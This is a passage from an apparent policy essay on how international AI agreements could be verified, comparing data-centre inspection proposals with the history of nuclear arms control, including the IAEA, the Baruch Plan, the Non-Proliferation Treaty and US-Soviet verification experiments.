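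Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. A technology with many civilian uses can still be open to inspection. The chemical industry supplies most of the economy, but countries that join the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention let inspectors into their plants under rules that protect trade secrets. Chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, though, whereas armed forces use AI for many tasks.

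### A narrow ban on superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. They expect a ban on developing superintelligence to be easier to check, because with current methods a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to distinguish from most commercial ones. No country's economy yet depends on superintelligence. States could also protect some secrets by keeping military AI out of the buildings that inspectors visit.

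Inspectors need to enter fewer buildings if the ban is narrower, but they still have to look closely at what happens inside. A company might train a permitted model and a forbidden one on the same chips, and inspectors couldn't tell from the size of the building which one it was training. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument weakens if developers learn to spread training across many sites or train with much less computing power.

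They also think monitoring can work even if it is far from perfect, because a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat. In the invented example, if building superintelligence in secret were worth less than 10, a state would comply without inspections and would need them only to reassure others. If it were worth 100, inspectors would have to cover 90 per cent of sites, and no deal would be possible if c were above about 11. So the amount of inspection a ban needs depends on whether governments believe they could control what they built.

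An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, considers a different US-China deal, in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. The deal would plausibly benefit both countries if each expected the other to keep developing AI and neither thought a small lead could become a lasting monopoly.

### Ways to reveal less

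An **information barrier** is a device or procedure that lets an inspector get an answer without seeing the secret data behind it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries had plutonium left over from dismantled weapons and wanted the IAEA to confirm that it wasn't used in new ones. But some of the plutonium was still in the shape of weapon parts, and its exact mass and composition were secret.

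The solution was to put a sealed container next to radiation detectors connected to a computer inside a shielded enclosure. The computer checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of the kind used in weapons and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors saw only lights that meant yes or no.

Each side then had to trust the machine. The host country wanted to be sure that it did not store or transmit secrets, while the inspectors worried that someone had rigged it to show a green light. Once the machine had measured a secret object, the inspectors could not take it away for examination. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. American scientists demonstrated a working prototype in 2000, but the countries never put the system into use.

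A **cryptographic commitment** binds a developer to its account of a training run without revealing that account. The developer records each stage of the run, puts the record through a hash function, a published procedure that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and gives inspectors only the fingerprint. If inspectors later ask to check a stage, the developer must produce a record that matches the fingerprint. An altered record would not match, because even a tiny change to the data changes the fingerprint.

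In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed using such records to check the training of AI models. Inspectors would pick stages at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trusted. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stages, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The checking computers would need access to the data, but the inspectors could see only the result. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, related methods can prove, without revealing private data, that a particular program produced a result from it.

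These methods depend on the security of the underlying mathematics, so a flaw like those Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 could undermine them. They also provide no information about a training run that the developer never recorded.

**Managed access** lets inspectors into a sensitive site under agreed restrictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country facing a surprise inspection to remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The country can also have inspectors see a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. In a data centre, the host could cover screens and labels while inspectors counted chips and traced cables.

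Restrictions like these give a cheating member places to hide violations. We can learn little about how serious this problem is from experience under the convention, because no member asked for a surprise inspection of another in the convention's first 25 years.

### Proposals for AI data centres

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, explains that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power and that large groups of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

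*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work follows the rules, that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. The paper identifies six largely independent methods for checking this. The table adds what a foreign inspector or agency might learn from each method besides whether the rules are being followed, inferred from how the method works.

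| Method | Readiness | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips that record their work | unsolved technical problems; may need new chips | weaknesses in the chip's design |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | need designing, building and testing | a model's design, if the device leaks |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | unsolved technical problems | when and how intensively a company trains |
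| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | could start soon | anything the employee knows |
| Interviews with staff | could start soon | who the key engineers are |
| National intelligence | already in use | anything the spies find |

The verification methods that are ready to use mostly depend on people providing information. They work better when a violation needs many accomplices, but they are less effective in countries where employees risk prison for talking to foreigners. Interviews would also give foreign intelligence services a chance to recruit engineers. Saddam Hussein had a similar fear that inspectors would find a way to reach his guards.

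Simple inspections could also begin quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from a Californian institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes that inspectors count chips and install cameras to check that the chips are not moved. This would confirm that a country had the chips it declared, but would not show what it was using them for.

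Checking that would require new equipment. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, such checks could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They would install specialised monitoring devices in data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results privately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers. This method avoids the Trilateral Initiative's problem of finding a processor that both sides trust, but inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

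By late 2026 this equipment was still under development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot system for repeating parts of a computation. Amodo, which would benefit from a market for such systems, wants them to keep model weights, training data and customer data from inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, reports that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

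*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a forum post from 1 December, argues that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would allow some of them to reopen. A shutdown is much more expensive than monitoring, but it reveals less, because inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without learning what it used to do.

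### What inspectors would still learn

Even a perfect information barrier would not hide where a data centre is. A country that joined a treaty would have to give others a list of its large sites, which saboteurs could use to choose targets. Satellites can already find many of these sites, so the disclosure would matter most for smaller or more secret ones. Cameras and power meters could show when a company started a big training run, which its competitors and foreign armed forces would like to know.

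Searching for undeclared computers would be more intrusive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that most dealt more with monitoring known data centres than with finding hidden ones. The paper cites the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to catalogue large data centres and located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch identified the owners of 15.7 million chips, but not necessarily their locations.

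Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, inspectors will have to look for smaller sites in far more places, including military bases. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden computers to become unworkable before the other parts of a treaty.

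A treaty could exempt military bases to protect their secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb, and Coe and Vaynman defend this as necessary to get a deal. An exemption for military data centres would be riskier, because an army with enough chips could train a forbidden model entirely on its own base, whereas Iran could not have made a bomb on an exempt base without nuclear material from elsewhere.

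## Who was admitted to nuclear agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union were preparing for nuclear war with each other when they helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency, which later sent inspectors to Iraq and Iran. Bringing the two rivals into one organisation took eleven years and one failed attempt.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose international controls on atomic energy. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, license and inspect the others, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered on behalf of the United States to stop making bombs, dispose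 of the existing ones and give the Authority the know-how.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have joined on the same terms as other states and shared the civil technology, but the United States would have given up its bombs only after the control system was working. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so foreigners would have been exploring Soviet territory while the American bombs still existed. Baruch also limited what he would disclose during the talks to what other delegates needed to understand his proposals. Anything more had to wait until states had ratified the treaty.

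Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | international control and inspection | a ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | kept until controls work | destroyed within three months |
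| Main risk | the Soviet Union opens up and the United States keeps its bombs | the United States disarms and the Soviet Union builds bombs in secret |
| Punishing violators | no veto | Security Council, with a veto |

The order mattered because neither side could take back information it gave up first, whether that was an American bomb design shared with Soviet scientists or the locations of Soviet factories, which American bomber crews could then target.

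Baruch also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment for violations. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. But most UN members at the time voted with the United States. In 1947 the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky argued that majority voting would turn the control agency into a trust under American domination, according to a record in the National Library of New Zealand.

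Ending the veto would probably have gained Baruch little, because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would have meant war, whatever the voting rules. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded his speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the abstention to Soviet unwillingness to surrender the veto. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, includes the explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both explanations suggest that better terms might have worked, but the documents in Wilson Center Digital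 Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb with the help of stolen American designs, and they tested one in August 1949.

In 1946 the United States had the kind of lead in nuclear weapons that Dario Amodei wants democracies to build in AI. The Soviet Union chose to build its own weapons rather than accept American terms, and succeeded within three years. This is a reason to doubt that a lead will make a rival accept the leader's terms, though a rival that couldn't steal the technology might have chosen differently. The episode offers little evidence on whether to admit rivals, since the United States was willing to admit the Soviet Union but the two could not agree on what membership required.

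### The founding of the IAEA

In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much less ambitious agency. It would spread civil nuclear technology and check that countries receiving help did not use it for weapons. No country would have to give up its bombs or let inspectors into its military bases. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the idea without a promise not to use nuclear weapons, but later dropped this condition.

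The United States drafted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency with seven friendly states and sent the draft to Moscow in July 1955. The next year, twelve states, including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, revised it in Washington, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history based on the agency's archives. So the Soviet Union joined the drafting while it could still change the text. The statute came into force in July 1957.

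Any state that belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies could become a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency by signing its statute within 90 days of its opening for signature and ratifying it (FCDO, 1958). Later applicants need the approval of the General Conference, in which every member sits, on the recommendation of the smaller Board of Governors. Both bodies must consider whether the applicant is able and willing to follow the principles of the UN Charter (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016). This is a very weak test of values, because almost every applicant has already accepted the Charter by joining the UN.

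The main contest was over seats on the Board, which makes most of the agency's important decisions. The first Board had 23 members, who got their places in four ways.

| Basis for a place | First holders |
|---|---|
| Most advanced in nuclear technology | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in a region without one of those five | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
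| Producing uranium or supplying technical help | Czechoslovakia, Portugal, Sweden |
| Election by all members | ten others, including Egypt, Pakistan and Romania |

The outgoing Board decides each year which states are the most advanced, so these places are permanent in practice. But no Board member has a veto. In 1957 the Soviet Union accepted the majority voting it had refused in 1946, probably because much less depended on the result. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can cut off help and report the state to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

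India's delegate warned in 1956 that a Board run by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. The complaint has lasted. In 1961 the General Conference voted to add elected seats, mainly to help Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African country. The Board then let Ghana and Tunisia attend with every right except a vote, an arrangement some members called second-class membership.

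China's Communist government joined the International Atomic Energy Agency only in 1984. The agency's Board agreed to create a permanent place for China "unanimously and even without any discussion", although African and Asian members had by then campaigned unsuccessfully for extra elected places for seven years. A 1999 amendment would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43, but by 2025 it had been accepted by 68 of the 120 states needed.

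Despite its uranium, Kazakhstan could not even stand for election, because a candidate must belong to a regional group and no group would admit it. After asking for three decades, Kazakhstan threatened in 2025 to run against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and the Far East group let it in.

An AI body could copy the IAEA by reserving seats for states with advanced AI industries. This would give the United States and China a reason to take part and include the governments with the most influence over developers. Choosing the other members would be harder. In 1988 an IAEA working group tried six criteria for allocating seats, including population, nuclear power, uranium production and financial contributions, and found none satisfactory on its own. An AI body would face similar disputes over whether to count chips, models or researchers.

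The IAEA is good evidence that rival states can share a governing board for decades, even through crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962. But this doesn't show that a rival will accept inspection, because the Soviet Union helped oversee checks that mostly applied to other countries, while its own weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, raised the number of nuclear-armed states to five. President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee whether the United States should try to keep the number at five. The committee concluded unanimously that the spread of nuclear weapons, even to friendly states, would harm American interests, according to the Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025). The Soviet Union had a similar view and particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb.

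The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It has two classes of member. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They may keep their weapons for the time being, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise to accept IAEA inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear technology.

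These terms suited the rivals far better than Baruch's had. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other, and the treaty required neither to disarm first. Hatz reports an argument that this mutual vulnerability made the NPT possible, and that the United States and China won't reach a comparable AI agreement until they agree on what stability in AI would mean.

China denounced the treaty as a superpower scheme to keep a monopoly. France refused to sign but said it would behave as if it had. Both joined in 1992. No existing member had to approve their entry, and the cut-off date let them enter as nuclear-weapon states without giving anything up. The Tiananmen Square killings had stalled China's trade negotiations but did not prevent it from joining the treaty.

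Joining seems to have changed China's behaviour gradually. American officials believed that China had given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States protested, and in 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. China's membership gave the Americans a stronger basis for complaint, but they also threatened sanctions, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

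India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty lets some members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Only states that tested a weapon before 1967 may keep them, so these three could now join only by disarming. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, the Belfer Center counts more than 190 parties to the treaty and only nine nuclear-armed states worldwide. The treaty is part of the reason there are so few, but many members never wanted a bomb, and American security guarantees persuaded others that they didn't need one.

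An AI treaty could also have two classes, with the United States and China allowed to develop frontier AI under agreed limits and other states given access to it in exchange for accepting inspections. But governments would find it much harder to agree on which states had reached the frontier of AI by a certain date than on which had tested a nuclear weapon, because seismologists can detect and date a nuclear explosion. The other states would also have to trust the leaders, and many non-nuclear states already complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament.

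The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained other countries for 22 years before China joined, which suggests that an AI treaty could also be useful without a rival that refuses to take part. But it could probably not wait that long for one of the two leading AI countries, because a dangerous model can spread by download.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Neither India nor France, a major nuclear supplier, had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its rules, including those on exports, did not bind them. In 1975 seven supplier countries began meeting privately in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. They were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

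The Soviet Union was included because a buyer refused by six suppliers could still get a plant without inspections from the seventh. It was also less of an obstacle than some American allies. It supported strict conditions, while France and West Germany were trying to sell sensitive plants to Pakistan and Brazil. Rivalry with the United States was therefore a poor guide to whether a country would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

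The group published its guidelines in 1978. Developing countries, which had no part in the early talks, complained that the suppliers had formed a cartel. The secrecy added to this complaint, but it also let governments discuss each other's planned sales without embarrassing their companies in public.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members and decides by consensus. China joined in 2004. In 2008 the United States won an exemption that lets members conduct nuclear trade with India despite its weapons. India applied for membership in 2016, and China has since helped to keep it out, arguing that new members should belong to the NPT. China also kept building reactors for Pakistan, saying that it had agreed to do so before it joined. Sceptics of Chinese membership in AI bodies fear that a rival could likewise use its veto to protect a friend and frustrate an opponent. But when China joined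 the group, it also accepted the guidelines for most of its nuclear sales.

The case for including a rival supplier is currently weaker for AI chips. Belfield notes that each item the group controls that has both civil and nuclear uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Almost all of these companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it, so these governments can restrict chips without China's help. If China learns to make and export comparable chips, a club without it will have the same gap the London talks were meant to close. That gap already exists for open models, because China is a leading supplier of them.

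### South Africa's place on the IAEA Board

None of the four admission decisions depended on human rights. The Soviet Union helped found the IAEA less than a year after crushing an uprising in Hungary. The best-known case in which human rights did matter is South Africa, which lost its place on the IAEA's Board in 1977 because of apartheid, the system of racial rule that denied most of its people the vote.

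South Africa held the seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors for the African state most advanced in nuclear technology. In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to reconsider this. Its resolution, IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), condemned apartheid and added that a government with no nuclear cooperation with the rest of Africa could not represent the continent. South Africa replied, in IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the statute required the Board to choose the most advanced state. This was a strong legal argument, since South Africa mined uranium, ran a research reactor and was building an enrichment plant. The Board nevertheless gave the seat to Egypt in 1977.

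The members did not hold each other to the standard they applied to South Africa. At the General Conference that September, Zaire, itself a dictatorship, welcomed South Africa's replacement, according to IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). At the same meeting, with an Iranian official presiding, members elected Iran and Romania to the Board. The Shah's secret police tortured prisoners, and Nicolae Ceaușescu ran one of the harshest governments in eastern Europe. South Africa's case was different because its laws discriminated by race, which the UN had condemned repeatedly, and because the people of many newly independent states had recently suffered something similar. Excluding it took a broad political majority, which few other repressive governments have faced.

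The dispute then turned to whether South Africa could attend at all. In New Delhi in December 1979, Nigeria proposed rejecting its delegates' credentials. The agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, reminded the conference that inspectors were checking South Africa's research reactor and would check two power stations. He also hoped that South Africa would join the NPT and open all its plants, including a pilot enrichment plant that inspectors could not visit. Western governments said they opposed apartheid but that the credentials were in order. Pakistan answered that keeping South Africa in so that it would honour its obligations would be "acquiescence in blackmail".

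The conference rejected South Africa's credentials by 49 votes to 24, with 9 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980). Finland objected that this amounted to suspending a member, for which the statute had a separate procedure. South Africa remained a member in name, and existing inspections continued.

South Africa was secretly building nuclear weapons and eventually made six bombs. In September 1977 its representative told the IAEA's General Conference that it did not intend to build any, according to the IAEA's *One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1977). The agency wrote to South Africa twice in 1984 and 1985, offering to inspect all its plants, and had received no reply when an IAEA report described the letters.

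South Africa's weapons programme had begun while the country was still on the Board, so exclusion did not start this defiance. Twenty years in one of the agency's most privileged places had not persuaded it to open the enrichment plant. Exclusion did not stop the programme either. South Africa started dismantling its bombs in 1989, as the Cold War and its war in Angola were ending and its leaders were preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. It joined the NPT in 1991, and the IAEA verified the dismantlement in 1993, according to Van Wyk's *Nuclear diplomacy as niche diplomacy*. South Africa later regained the African place on the Board and was elected its chair in 2016, according to SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016).

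South Africa's inspection agreements did not depend on its seat on the Board, so members could deny a repressive government the Board's prestige and influence without releasing it from its obligations. This is the feature of the case most useful to an AI body, but it would be harder to copy if the body inspected only members willing to be inspected, since a government that lost its vote might leave.

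### Atoms for Peace and the spread of weapons

The nuclear bodies admitted most states that wanted to join, and members often got help with nuclear technology. Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that American law at first barred the transfer of this technology, from 1946 to 1954. The Soviet Union and Britain still tested bombs during those years. Under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States began to supply reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully.

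Some of this help went to countries that later built weapons. According to *Into the Cold War*, South Africa bought its first research reactor, SAFARI-1, under a 1957 agreement with the United States, which also supplied highly enriched uranium to fuel it. American institutions trained Indian scientists, and American firms helped India design a plant for extracting plutonium.

The plutonium for the 1974 test came from the CIRUS reactor, which Canada agreed to give India in 1956. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not define that term and gave inspectors no access. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada had warned India against such a test in 1971, and it ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the explosion.

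This failure came from giving aid with too few conditions. India's membership of the IAEA did not cause it, because Canada gave India the reactor a year before the agency existed. But the agency could do nothing about the reactor, and India kept its permanent seat on the Board after the test.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the American political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. Civil projects train people and build facilities that a government can later use for a bomb, which makes starting a weapons programme cheaper.

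Countries that want a bomb may be more eager for civil nuclear aid, which could make aid look dangerous even if it had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 10 secretly want nuclear weapons. Eight of those 10 obtain civil aid, as do 36 of the other 90. Half of the countries that want weapons start a programme, whether or not they get aid, and none of the others do. Then 4 of the 44 recipients have a weapons programme (9 per cent), compared with 1 of the 56 non-recipients (about 2 per cent). Fuhrmann tried to allow for this statistically, but nobody can measure governments' secret intentions well.

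Other researchers disagree about which kind of help matters. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that weapons spread through sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs or plants for making bomb material, not through ordinary civil aid. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. Such programmes increase a country's technical ability, but they also make a weapons effort easier to detect, and the country's reliance on foreign suppliers leaves it more exposed to sanctions.

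The numbers partly support the critics. Acton counted 71 states, plus Taiwan, with significant amounts of nuclear material, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But a few projects that lead to a bomb can outweigh many harmless ones. Refusing to share technology also does not always stop it from spreading. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all enrich uranium with centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco, a European company.

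In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that IAEA aid was linked to weapons programmes when it went to projects related to producing and handling nuclear fuel. The agency also helps members with medicine and farming, which are much less useful for making a bomb. An AI body could make a similar distinction by offering every member training for regulators and hospital staff, but requiring inspections before helping a government obtain a large data centre.

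## What nuclear rivals told each other and what they withheld

In the early 1960s the United States wanted the Soviet Union to lock its nuclear weapons more securely. A Soviet officer who fired one without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted.

American engineers had recently invented a suitable lock, the permissive action link, which keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. They developed it after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech in Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy the idea.

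Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared this disclosure with three later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

| Other country | Period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | the idea of a coded lock | shared it |
| China | 1990–99 | complex devices | withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | complex devices | withheld them |
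| Russia | 1994–2007 | complex devices | shared them |

China reportedly asked for help with such locks in the 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it thought explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did exchange methods of guarding nuclear material, but this contact ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. The two countries later cooperated on civil nuclear security and opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016. Official contact has since broken down again, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit. NTI brought experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026.

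Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize one of Pakistan's weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost 100 million dollars helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, providing helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, but had not shared the locks it used on its own weapons.

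Russia got far more help. The heads of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites in early 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure. Their engineers then worked together for years.

### Why simple ideas travel more easily

Ding argues that the complexity of a technology determines how a state can share it. McNaughton could convey the basic idea of a coded lock in a few sentences. Soviet engineers could then build their own version without showing the Americans anything or learning how the American lock worked.

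Later locks were much harder to explain. They sit deep inside the weapon, so a thief can't bypass them without breaking it, and they disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. To fit one, an engineer has to know how the weapon's firing system works and how the lock behaves in heat, cold or an accident. Much of this knowledge comes from experience and isn't written in any manual, so engineers from the two countries would have to spend a lot of time together to share it. According to Hatz's summary of the argument, this requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

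The country receiving help also has to trust the supplier. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

Another possible explanation for the four outcomes is political risk, since few politicians want to be seen helping an enemy with its bombs. But the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union just after the two had come close to war, and refused the devices to Pakistan when Pakistan was a partner in the war in Afghanistan. Political risk may still matter, though its effect is hard to separate from that of complexity. A programme of laboratory visits, unlike a speech, needs money from Congress and gives opponents years to attack it.

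Spying scandals also help explain why contact with China ended in 1999, but not why the United States had refused to share the locks before then. The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, ten months before the 1994 agreement, and Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents who also spied for Moscow, in 2001. American and Russian laboratories kept working together despite these arrests. But neither man had worked in a weapons laboratory, so their arrests did less to discredit scientific exchanges than the accusations against China did.

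Fear of encouraging the spread of nuclear weapons, as a reason for refusing to supply locks for them, fits Pakistan best. Some officials thought that supplying locks would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping other countries get nuclear weapons, or reward Pakistan for its tests. Locks could also make a government more willing to keep its weapons assembled and ready to use. None of this explains the refusal to supply locks to China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear power.

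The United States was also more eager to help Russia than to help the others. After the Soviet collapse, unpaid guards were protecting thousands of warheads, and Congress was willing to pay for better security. With only four cases, it is impossible to tell whether this urgency or trust between engineers explains the help Russia received, and only one of the four involved a simple idea. Ding's account is therefore more convincing about how complex help has to be delivered than about why a government decides to offer it.

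### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet weapons scientists began working together before the Cold War ended, on how to verify a treaty that neither country had ratified. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States doubted that earthquake sensors alone were enough to check whether the Soviet Union was complying. An explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others, so a legal Soviet test could look like a violation.

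In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test. The purpose, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), was to help them agree on how to verify the treaty. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams brought their own monitoring equipment to each test, according to *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

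The Soviet Union and the United States compared two ways of measuring the power of an underground nuclear explosion. The Soviets preferred to measure the shock waves from far away, while the Americans preferred CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into the ground close to the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly it gets shorter. A more powerful explosion crushes it faster. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that each side would try both methods and share the data.

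Each country let the other side's weapons scientists into its test site and showed them the power of one explosion and the rock around it, but kept the design of its bomb secret. Secrecy took some care, because a cable a few metres from a bomb could pick up electrical signals that reveal how the bomb works. Rules the two governments later agreed on let the host install devices to block such signals.

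After the second test, the White House said in another statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive. The White House was not a neutral judge, since it wanted Moscow to accept the method for routine use. But Moscow did accept it for larger tests, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so American scientists never used the new rules to measure one. The personal contacts may have mattered more. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He became Russia's atomic energy minister in 1992 and held the post while the laboratories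 built up their cooperation. This fits Ding's argument that trust between engineers comes before sharing complex devices, and suggests that working together on a narrow measurement problem is one way to build that trust.

### New START's exchange of data

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, made disclosure routine. It came into force in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

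| Subject | What each side disclosed | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | numbers, types, locations and a serial number for each | plans for using them |
| Warheads on deployed missiles | the number on each missile | their design |
| Missile flight tests | recorded data from up to five tests a year | data from the other tests |
| Warheads in storage and short-range weapons | nothing | everything |

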